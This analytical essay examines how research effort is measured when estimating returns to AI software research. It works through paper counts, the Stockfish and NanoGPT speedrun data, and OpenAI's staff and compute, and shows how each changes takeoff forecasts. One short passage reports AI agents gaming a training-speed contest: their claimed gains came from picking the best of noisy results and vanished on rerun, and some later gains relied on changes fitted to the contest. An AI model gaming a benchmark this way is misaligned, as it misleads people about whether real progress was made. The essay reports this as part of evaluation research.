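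Ordinary statistical error is a bigger worry. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months. With the same author count, r would be 3.3 at 4 months and 0.52 at 25 months. Erdil and colleagues report a narrower 90% interval for vision, 0.82 to 2.42, because they treat the 9-month doubling time as exact.

For linear programming, the weak point is the author count rather than the measured progress. The ninefold efficiency gain comes from running old and new programs on both old and new computers, so inflated claims in papers can hardly affect it.

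For vision, r depends more on the choice of efficiency measure than on whether effort per author halved. With Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time and the same growth in authors, r is 0.82, and halving effort per author over ten years raises it only to 0.91. These values are probably too low, because matching AlexNet is an easy target and the reruns stop in 2019.

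## Whether a paper still stands for the same amount of work

Nobody has directly measured effort per paper in machine learning, but there is good evidence on how many people write the papers and how often they publish, and some evidence on how much of the writing language models now do.

### Growth in papers and in authors

Coakley and colleagues count 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of about 26% a year. One of the five, IJCAI, did not take place in 2014, so the true rate is a little lower. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, about 18% a year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

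ICLR and ICML have since grown much faster than that. The table compares their official 2026 figures (ICLR, 2026; ICML, 2026) with the 2025 figures in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

| Conference | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,672 | 19,525 | 3,703 | 5,355 |
| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | 3,260 | 6,552 |

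People probably didn't spend twice as many hours on machine learning research in the year that ICML submissions doubled. Adding up submissions also counts some projects more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

Over a longer period, nearly all the growth in papers has come from growth in the number of authors. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divide each paper equally among its authors, so four co-authors each get a quarter of a paper. The number of papers then equals the number of authors times their average output. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, growth in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. The share exceeds 100% because average output fell slightly. For ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025, the share is 101.4%.

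A forecaster would therefore get almost the same long-run growth rate from counting authors as from counting papers. If the same ratio held in computer vision, switching from authors to papers would raise r only from 1.45 to about 1.49. Deciding which papers belong to the field has a much larger effect.

Earlier evidence from computer science as a whole is similar. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that publications grew by 9.3% a year, while the average author's number of papers grew by less than 2%, mostly because people collaborated more. When credit for each paper was split among its authors, output per author had fallen.

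Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, seem to find the opposite, that AI papers per person doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 a year. But they divide by the number of university faculty, which leaves out students. A professor who supervises twice as many students can appear on twice as many papers without anyone working faster. AI faculty nearly doubled over the same decade, so papers roughly quadrupled. A forecaster who used faculty instead of papers as the research input would get about half the growth rate, and so about twice the r.

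In Li and colleagues' data, authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output, but the average stayed flat because many newcomers had low output. Suppose 1,000 authors each produce 0.5 papers a year. Four years later they produce 0.6 each, and 1,000 newcomers produce 0.4 each. The numbers of papers and authors have both doubled and average output is still 0.5, but it is far from clear that effort has doubled.

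### More names on each paper

A unique-author count gives equal weight to someone who spent two weeks on one experiment and a doctoral student who spent the whole year on the project. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that author lists have grown across many fields, which makes this problem worse.

Suppose that an average paper takes e person-years of work. If the average paper has *a* authors and the average author appears on *p* papers a year, each counted author does

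e · p / a

person-years of work in the field. If teams grow from three people to six while p and e stay the same, the number of authors doubles for the same number of papers, and each name stands for half as much work. The unique-author count then grows faster than full-time effort.

The ratio p/a is the average output that Li and colleagues measure. In AI it has hardly changed, because people joined more papers as teams grew. The remaining factor is e, the size of a paper, which affects paper counts and author counts equally.

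Counting only first authors is a partial check on whether occasional helpers distort the growth rate, since in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. Growth in first authors accounts for 97.4% of the growth in AI papers. An r based on first authors would be about 5% higher than one based on all authors, so occasional helpers have probably not distorted the long-run growth rate by much. The check fails if first authors now spend less of the year on each paper.

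There are reasons to think that a paper now represents more work than it used to, and others to think it represents less. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that words related to computing power became more common in abstracts between 2012 and 2021, by 17.8% in academic papers and 33.0% in industry papers. Papers from the same year also differ in the resources behind them. At NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did.

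In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers by the same people with small variations on one theme. ICML now requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions. The complaint suggests that some papers contain less work than before, but the organisers don't say how many.

### Language models and output per author

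*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how language models affect publication. It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law).

Kusumegi and colleagues identified users of language models from their abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the two versions, and looked for the pattern of the rewritten versions in later abstracts. An author counted as a user from their first flagged abstract. The researchers then compared each user's submission rate before and after that date with the rate of similar unflagged authors.

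Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. These figures are probably too high. Authors can be flagged as adopters only when they submit a paper, so the recorded date of adoption tends to fall when their output is already high. Li and colleagues warn of this bias. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, and they left out the core AI subfields to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research. The 36.2% is therefore not an estimate for machine learning.

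Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Polished prose is therefore no longer a sign of careful work, but these results do not establish that the average AI-assisted paper contains less research.

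Whether the extra papers lower effort per paper depends on which hours the tools save. Suppose a paper takes 100 hours, 70 for research and 30 for writing, and a language model reduces the writing to 5 hours. A researcher can now finish a third more papers in the same working year, each with the same 70 hours of research. The relevant effort, research, has also risen by a third, so the paper count measures the increase correctly. If the researcher instead splits the same amount of research across a third more papers, research effort per paper falls by a quarter.

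Kusumegi and colleagues' results give some support to the first possibility. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. We would expect such a gap if the models mainly saved people the trouble of writing in a second language. But the data end in mid-2024, before AI agents could do much of the experimental work.

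### Machine-written submissions in 2026

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate from changes in word frequency that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. More recent figures for machine learning are much higher.

NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on two of its smaller tracks. Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags those it classifies as machine-written. In samples from the datasets and evaluations track, the share of papers with at least half their passages flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. In the track for position papers, which argue for a view, it rose from 28.5% to 70.5%.

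The rise is more reliable than the levels. Pangram flagged no paper this heavily in a set from 2022, before ChatGPT, but its results depend on passage length. With passages of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% flagged falls from 42.7% to 12.7%, partly because Pangram misses more machine-written text in short passages. A flag also doesn't show who ran the experiments or how long they took.

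ICLR's figures on authors are more useful for judging effort. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR says machine learning conferences have traced much of the recent rise in submissions to such papers. Reviewers accepted them at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members, although some were excellent. The organisers add that people can now use AI systems to produce something that looks like a paper, even if they cannot check its main claims.

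This group can explain at most about half of ICLR's growth. Twenty per cent of 19,525 is about 3,900 papers, while submissions rose by about 7,900 in a year. Even if there had been no such papers in 2025, other submissions would still have grown by about a third.

A paper published after 2023 may not represent the same amount of work as one published before. Erdil and colleagues' estimates largely avoid this problem because their data end in 2022 for vision and earlier for the other three fields. Extending those series to 2026 would add years in which effort per paper may have changed quickly.

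AI can inflate author counts too. They don't rise when someone who was already publishing writes extra papers, but they include newcomers who could not have produced a paper without AI. *Smaller, Younger, and More Impactful* (2026), which uses 147,074 papers from the PLoS and Nature journals, links AI-assisted writing to smaller teams. If teams shrink and people publish as often as before, the number of papers may start to grow faster than the number of authors.

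### A jump inside a short window

Suppose the log of the number of researchers in a field grows by 0.2 a year and the log of software efficiency by 0.3, so the true r is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. AI tools then raise papers per researcher by a third over two years without adding any research. That adds ln(4/3), or about 0.29, to the log growth in papers over those two years.

| Years in the estimate | Growth in efficiency (log, total) | Growth in researchers | Growth in papers | Estimated r |
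|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Last ten | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 1.31 |

The two-year estimate falls below 1 and wrongly implies that progress would slow if AI took over the research. The ten-year estimate is only 13% too low, because the same jump is spread over five times as much growth. If the number of papers per researcher then stays at the new level, an estimate that starts after the jump will be 1.5 again.

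A short window misleads even if all the extra papers contain real research and the count is accurate. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, an extra third of effort over those two years raises the growth in efficiency only from 0.60 to 0.65, and the estimated r is about 0.95. This estimate is too low because the growth-ratio method requires steady growth, and efficiency has not had time to respond to the extra effort.

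### Better ways to count

A natural fix is to count full-time-equivalent authors. If the newcomers to the field that grew from 1,000 authors to 2,000 spend half their working time on it, while everyone else works on it full time, effort has grown only to 1,500 full-time equivalents. The plain author count therefore gives too low a value for r.

It is hard to find out how much time people spend on research. Dividing each paper among its authors doesn't help, because the shares add up to the number of papers. Publication histories help a little. Li and colleagues found that most authors who were new to the computer science section of arXiv had published elsewhere before. Some had moved from other subjects and brought new effort to the field. Others were already doing computer science and had only started to post it there, which adds to the author count but not to effort. For long-run growth,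 the number of first authors is probably the best substitute now available for data on time spent.

Citation weights are less promising. Suppose a forecaster weights each paper by the citations it gets in its first three years. If the average is c, the weighted count is c · M, which grows at g_M + g_c. In a growing field c tends to rise, because there are more later papers to cite the earlier ones. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its year removes this inflation, but the weights then average 1, so the weighted count is just M, the count the forecaster wanted to correct.

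Citation-weighted counts also favor successful results, so like replication-weighted counts, they leave out the effort spent on honest failures. They also don't reliably exclude illusory gains. The 2017 metric learning paper that compared its method with rivals running on an older network was widely cited. Later papers may cite such a method as a baseline, which gives it more weight than a careful paper that nobody noticed.

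Weighting papers by citations may be less reliable in large fields. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that where researchers publish many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well known, and new work has more trouble attracting attention. Two papers that took the same effort can therefore get very different weights because one appeared when the field was small. Citation habits are also changing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that users of language models cite work that is on average about 0.38 years newer.

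Counting only papers at selective conferences removes some of the weakest work but does not keep the standard fixed, because organisers may accept a similar share of a much larger pool. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions in both 2025 and 2026, so the number of papers it accepted doubled along with submissions. ICLR's share fell from 32% to 27%, but the number it accepted still rose by 45%.

Like the choice of field, the choice of venues changes the long-run estimate. Using the growth of Coakley and colleagues' five conferences as the input for vision would give an r of 4 instead of 1.45. This doesn't correct the 1.45 estimate, because the five conferences publish work on all of AI and exclude the main vision conferences.

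Conference rules can also make publication counts harder to compare across years. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) lists seven conferences that limit each author to between 7 and 25 submissions. For 2027, ICLR has set a limit of 20 papers per author and allows each person only one paper on which no author is a qualified reviewer. The 20-paper limit should matter little, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The one-paper limit could matter more, because about 8% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors and came from people who had submitted several such papers. ICLR's organisers also expect that some newcomers will be tempted to add a qualified reviewer who did none of the work, which would lengthen author lists without adding any research.

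## Measuring effort by experiments, staff and computing power

Publication counts leave out most failed research, and they rise when people learn to write papers faster. Some forecasters have therefore used measures that don't depend on publication, such as the number of experiments researchers run or the amount of computing power they use.

### Tests of a chess engine

The best record of this kind belongs to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Developers propose changes to its code, and a system called Fishtest tests them by having volunteers' computers play games between the current version and the changed one. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, each computer downloads and compiles both versions, plays a batch of games in the background and uploads the results.

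Fishtest uses a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Roughly, it compares the hypothesis that the change makes the program usefully stronger with the hypothesis that it doesn't. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* gives the current version of the test, and an older forum thread, *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, works through an example. The change passes if the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises above 2.94 and fails if it drops below −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, the results must be about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which allows an error rate of about 5% in each direction. In the example, each player has 15 seconds plus a little extra per move, and a change that passes then faces a second test with about a minute per player.

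If the two tests are independent, a useless change has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. Each changed version plays against the current version with the same thinking time, so a developer cannot make a change look good by choosing a weak baseline. The count of tests includes changes that fail.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests completed per day. They measured progress by converting Stockfish's gains in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, into software efficiency. A gain of ΔE points counts as multiplying efficiency by e^(ΔE/143), so about 99 points equal one doubling. This gave them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024, compared with one for each field where they counted authors. Epoch AI describes such frequent data on software research as the exception.

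With this much data, they could estimate λ and β separately, at 0.39 and 0.48. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The Stockfish data also reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004), a minimal test that the US productivity data failed. When they fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, including the number of tests improved the predictions only slightly.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23% a year) gives a very different r, 2.4.

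The two estimates differ because Stockfish's efficiency was not growing at a steady rate. With r at 0.83, a 23% annual rise in testing would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The 55% average includes early years when many easy improvements remained. On a smooth path with the fitted exponents and the same average over eleven years, growth would start at about 190% a year and slow to about 28%. About five-sixths of the total gain on that path, measured in logarithms, would have happened even if the number of tests had never risen. Using the growth ratio wrongly attributes all of the gain to the rise in testing.

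The same error is probably smaller in fast-growing AI fields. The effect of the starting point fades at a rate of λ times the growth in research input, and the number of computer vision authors grew nearly three times as fast as the number of Stockfish tests. But if λ is as low in vision as in Stockfish, the starting point could still affect a ten-year estimate.

The 0.83 estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, which includes 1. The estimate also depends on the conversion from Elo. If a doubling of efficiency were worth 80 points instead of 99, r would be about 1.02. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

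The effort behind each test also varies. Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many games, so if improvements have shrunk, a recent test represents more computation than an early one. The number of tests would then understate the growth in effort, and the estimate of r would be too high. The count also leaves out the time developers spend thinking and any research done elsewhere. In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and few people would measure the effort behind that advance by the number of tests.

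Stockfish is useful mainly as evidence about the method, and its r is much weaker evidence about AI. A chess engine has one clear measure of success, and volunteers can test a change at home. Testing an idea for training a language model may require a very expensive experiment, and the idea may work on a small model but not on a large one.

### Hours spent on a training contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One record introduced Muon, the optimizer that later did fairly well in Wen and colleagues' retest.

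Training time is a reasonable measure of software efficiency here because the hardware is fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had AI models estimate how many operations each record-setting run used, and found that the estimates fell about as fast as the training time.

The list of records contains only successes, so a forecaster who counts them will miss the failed attempts. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) tried to estimate the hours worked instead. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total. These records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours behind one record on mostly unsuccessful exploration.

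METR also used a language model to estimate the hours spent on each record, based on the code and the discussion around it. The estimates were too low for the six records where METR could compare them with the contributors' own figures, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. This gave a total of about 1,650 hours for the whole contest and, since early 2025, about 16 hours for each 1% improvement.

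The work needed for each 1% reduction in training time stayed about the same as that time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If ideas had been getting harder to find, each 1% should have taken longer, so METR estimates that β was close to zero over that doubling of training speed. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. A β of exactly zero would make r infinite.

METR does not calculate r for the whole contest, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If A starts at 1 and λ is 1, the law of motion makes A^β − 1 proportional to the total hours worked so far. The speedup was roughly 14-fold after about 330 hours and 33-fold after 1,650. A β of about 1.9 fits both points, which gives an r of about 0.5.

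The whole contest therefore suggests an r of 0.5, and its last doubling suggests that r has no upper limit. The main reason is probably that early contributors imported known techniques from papers and software libraries, and the 330 hours do not include the research behind those techniques. METR found that an original idea took about eight times as many hours per 1% as an imported one. If each early hour stood for eight hours of original research, β would be about 0.26 and r nearly 4. Leaving out research done elsewhere can change r much more than the decline in effort per author did for computer vision.

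Estimates of the hours worked are uncertain even for recent records. The language model estimated roughly 7 hours for one record, but the contributor reported about 40, because a lot of reading and experimentation had ended in a small change to the code. According to the same study, another contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about ideas or discussing them. The per-record estimates exclude those hours, which equal nearly a third of METR's total for the entire contest.

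Counting experiments instead of hours would not solve the problem now that AI agents can run them. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 chip-hours. They worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The record fell by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A forecaster who counted each run as a unit of effort would see a very large rise in research input but very little progress.

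Many of the experiments that AI agents run differ only in small changes to the settings. In METR's experiments, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. Agents can also produce illusory gains by keeping the best of many noisy results. In a contest to speed up training, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but METR found no improvement when it reran their solutions. Two newer models made real gains of 1% to 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 50% to 60% of those gains, and the rest relied on changes fitted too closely to the contest.

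### Staff and chips at OpenAI

Companies pay for staff and computing power whether or not a project works, so both measures include failures. They also cover work that companies never publish. Ho and Whitfill used them to make a second estimate of r for language models, based on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025.

A combined measure of research input adds the growth of computing power and the growth of staff, each multiplied by a weight. If a company divides its budget sensibly and markets are competitive, the weight on computing power should equal its share of research spending. For example, if two-thirds of the budget goes to chips and one-third to people, using 1% more chips raises research input by about two-thirds of 1%. Otherwise, the company could do more research by moving money from one to the other.

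Ho and Whitfill guess that the share for computing power is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. In logarithms, they put the growth of computing power at 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), of staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and of software efficiency at 1.1 (3-fold). This gives

research input growth = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The paper count for language models gave an r above 1. If efficiency grows at 1.1 a year, the number of papers must have grown more slowly than that, while OpenAI's staff and computing power together grew slightly faster than 1.1.

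Both results could be accurate for what they measure. OpenAI expanded unusually fast after it released ChatGPT, but it also benefited from research at universities and other companies. If half of its effective research input came from outside and grew at 0.5 a year, total input grew at about 0.83 a year and r is 1.33. The company measure covers unpublished work and failed experiments better than a paper count does, but it misses outside research that a paper count at least partly includes.

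The 0.96 is also too close to 1 to show whether r is above or below it. The table changes one of Ho and Whitfill's figures at a time.

| Change | Growth in research input (log, per year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Weight on computing power is 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Weight on computing power is 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Staff grows 1.6-fold a year | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.15 | 1.10 |
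| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.15 | 2.0 |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports both the lower staff growth and the 3.5-fold efficiency growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived the 3.5-fold figure from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and its 95% interval is so wide that r could be anywhere from 0.58 to 3.1. The 10-fold figure is Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress.

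Even the weights are easy to get wrong. When Whitfill and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's calculation, they put the 0.67 weight on labour instead of computing power, probably by mistake. With the weights reversed this way and everything else the same, r would be 1.10.

Ho and Whitfill take the computing figure from OpenAI's annual spending. A dollar buys more computation each year, so the number of operations has grown faster than spending. If the difference is 0.3 a year, research input grew at about 1.35 and r is 0.81. Some of the new staff surely worked in sales or support. If research staff grew at only 0.6 a year, r would be 1.03.

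### Whether chips can replace researchers

Fixed weights are a reasonable approximation if researchers and computing power can partly replace each other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether they can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how readily companies switch between employees and computing power when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

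Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the first version of their model, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and labor at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

Their second version assumes that experiments must grow with a company's largest models to be useful. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research but its main models also need ten times as much, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. In this version, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

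| Data used | σ, computing power | σ, full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all of these checks. But when the computing prices change, the first version gives 0.89, which is below 1, so the inputs are mild complements in that version too.

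The data cannot show which version is right. The staff figures include employees who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is the computing power for research, which Whitfill and Wu set at one-third of training computation for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, the number of full-scale experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, therefore never changes in their data. The fraction may also be badly wrong, since Whitfill and colleagues later assumed that training accounts for only a tenth of OpenAI's total research and training computation.

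The value of σ affects r because it determines which input matters more when computing power and staff grow at different rates. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, computing power grows faster. If the two inputs could replace each other freely, computing power would come to dominate, research input would grow at nearly 1.3 a year, and r would be about 0.85. If neither could replace the other, research input could grow only as fast as staff, the scarcer input, and r would be about 1.3.

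In the second, more extreme version, research input does not grow at all if the number of full-scale experiments stays constant and nothing can replace them. Efficiency could then keep growing steadily only if ideas were not getting harder to find.

### Using computing power alone

A simpler approach is to treat computing power for experiments as the only input. Whitfill and colleagues do this in their forecast of how slower growth in computing power would affect AI agents. They argue that this assumption simplifies the model and is plausible if experiments limit progress more than researchers' time does. They also say that it rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecast cannot be evidence against one.

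With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, this measure gives an r of 1.1 / 1.3, or about 0.85. Counting only staff would give an r of about 1.3. If staff and computing power had grown at the same rate, a forecaster would get the same r from either one.

The two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had the opposite experience. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all of their records. But a speedrun model trains in under two minutes. At a company whose models take months to train, researchers may have many more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

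A measure based on computing power includes failed experiments, which is its main advantage over a paper count. Its main disadvantage is that it counts careful and careless experiments equally if they use the same number of operations. The computation needed for an informative experiment may also rise as models grow. If so, computing power grows faster than the number of useful experiments, and the estimate of r is too low.

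### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues measure research input for the whole US economy as spending divided by wages. Between 1948 and 2014, this input grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, so the ratio of productivity growth to input growth is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate is 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues' fit gives 0.25. These values are much lower than those for software, but they describe a whole economy.

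Spending includes failures and unpublished work, but converting it into research input requires dividing by the right wage. Apart from the problem of falling ability, using the average graduate's wage can go wrong when one field booms. Suppose AI companies double their spending on researchers, but competition for the same people doubles their pay. The companies have no more researchers than before, yet dividing by the average graduate's wage makes research input appear to double, so the estimated r is too low.

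Dividing spending by wages also works badly for computing power, the largest part of an AI company's budget. Suppose a company spends the same amount on computing power two years in a row while the price per operation falls by 30%. It can run about 43% more computation in the second year, but if wages have not changed, spending divided by wages stays the same. A forecaster would do better to divide spending on staff by researchers' pay and spending on chips by the price of computation, then combine the two as Ho and Whitfill do.

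### Code as a measure of effort

Code has become a poor measure of research input now that AI systems write so much of it. Its main appeal is convenience, since companies and public websites record every change automatically.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It matched developers with similar ones and compared their activity before and after they adopted AI tools. Commits, or saved sets of changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines. The cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

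The increase was much smaller for finished work. Demirer and colleagues found that while commits rose 180%, the number of projects rose 50% and releases rose only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so human work still limits how much software reaches users.

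Suppose that software efficiency and real research effort both grow at 1.1 a year in natural logarithms, so the true r is 1. Over two years, every researcher adopts autonomous agents that raise commits by 180% but add no real effort. Commits would then grow by 2.2 + 1.03, or 3.23, and the estimated r would be 0.68. If the forecaster counted releases instead, and the agents raised those by 30%, the estimate would be 0.89. The agents probably add some real effort, but neither count measures how much.

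Other studies report very different effects on code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. METR cites Anthropic's report that one of its models led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code its staff merged, and warns that such figures are hard to translate into research productivity. These studies cover different tools and groups of people, so they don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who used code output to measure effort would have to decide which increase to subtract.

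Weighting each code change by the effort behind it might give a better measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. However, effort is hard to judge from code. The speedrun record, for example, took 40 hours but left only a small change to the code. Like published papers, merged code also leaves out most failed experiments.

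### How the measures compare

The values of r below come from different fields and methods, so differences between them do not come only from the choice of input.

| Measure | What it counts | Includes failures? | What it misses | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Stockfish | Proposed changes that volunteers' computers test | Yes | Thinking time, research done elsewhere and the size of each test | 0.83 (growth ratio 2.4) |
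| Hours on the NanoGPT speedrun | Estimated hours behind each record | Partly | Research behind imported techniques and people who set no record | About 0.5 for the whole contest, no upper limit for the last doubling |
| Staff and computing power at OpenAI | Employees and spending on chips, weighted by cost | Yes | Research outside the company | 0.96 |
| Computing power alone | Computation for experiments | Yes | Researchers' time and the quality of experiments | About 0.85 with OpenAI's figures |
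| Spending divided by wages, US economy | The number of researchers that the money could pay for | Yes | Changes in researchers' ability and relative pay | 0.25–0.32 |
| Code activity | Commits, merged code or releases | Mostly no | Thinking, failed experiments and how much of the code AI wrote | No estimate |
| Papers on language models | Published papers | Only if published | Unpublished work at companies | Above 1 |

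## What the correction does to forecasts of accelerating AI progress

Forecasters use r to predict what would happen once AI systems do all the research on AI software, a period they often call *takeoff*. Some of the best-known takeoff forecasts start from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which uses a unique-author count. If effort per author halved over the ten years that estimate covers, r is about 1.63 instead of 1.45, a rise of about 12%. Most of the other steps between an author count and a forecast change r by more than that.

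### From author counts to takeoff models

Eth and Davidson round the vision estimate to 1.4 and give it more weight than the estimates for the other fields. They recognise that the author count may be a poor measure of research input, because the average quality of researchers may have changed. They also make a rough estimate without using publications. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Because input grew so slowly, an error of one percentage point in its growth rate would change r to 3.5 or 4.7.

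Training efficiency leaves out improvements made after the main training run and only partly captures new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of 2, so their best guess is a range of 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware. Raising both ends by 12% gives 0.56 to 2.2. This range still includes 1, so their conclusion that acceleration is plausible but uncertain stays the same.

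Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adjusts separately for each of these effects.

| Step | Factor | Median r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate from author counts | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
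| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Their model runs many simulations, drawing r from between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. About 58% of the draws are above 1. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years.

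An error in the author count carries through all of these steps proportionally. If the starting value is 12% too low, the final median should be about 1.35, and the share of draws above 1 rises from 58% to 64%. But the factor of 2 for capabilities is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives a final median of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. The uncertainty in this factor therefore affects the result more than a halving of effort per author.

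The factor of 0.56 may already correct for some inflation in measured progress. Davidson and Houlden get it by replacing the 9-month doubling time for vision with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, and they attribute the difference to growing hardware. Inflated scores could also explain part of the difference. A forecaster who uses this factor and also lowers measured progress to account for inflated scores may be correcting for the same error twice.

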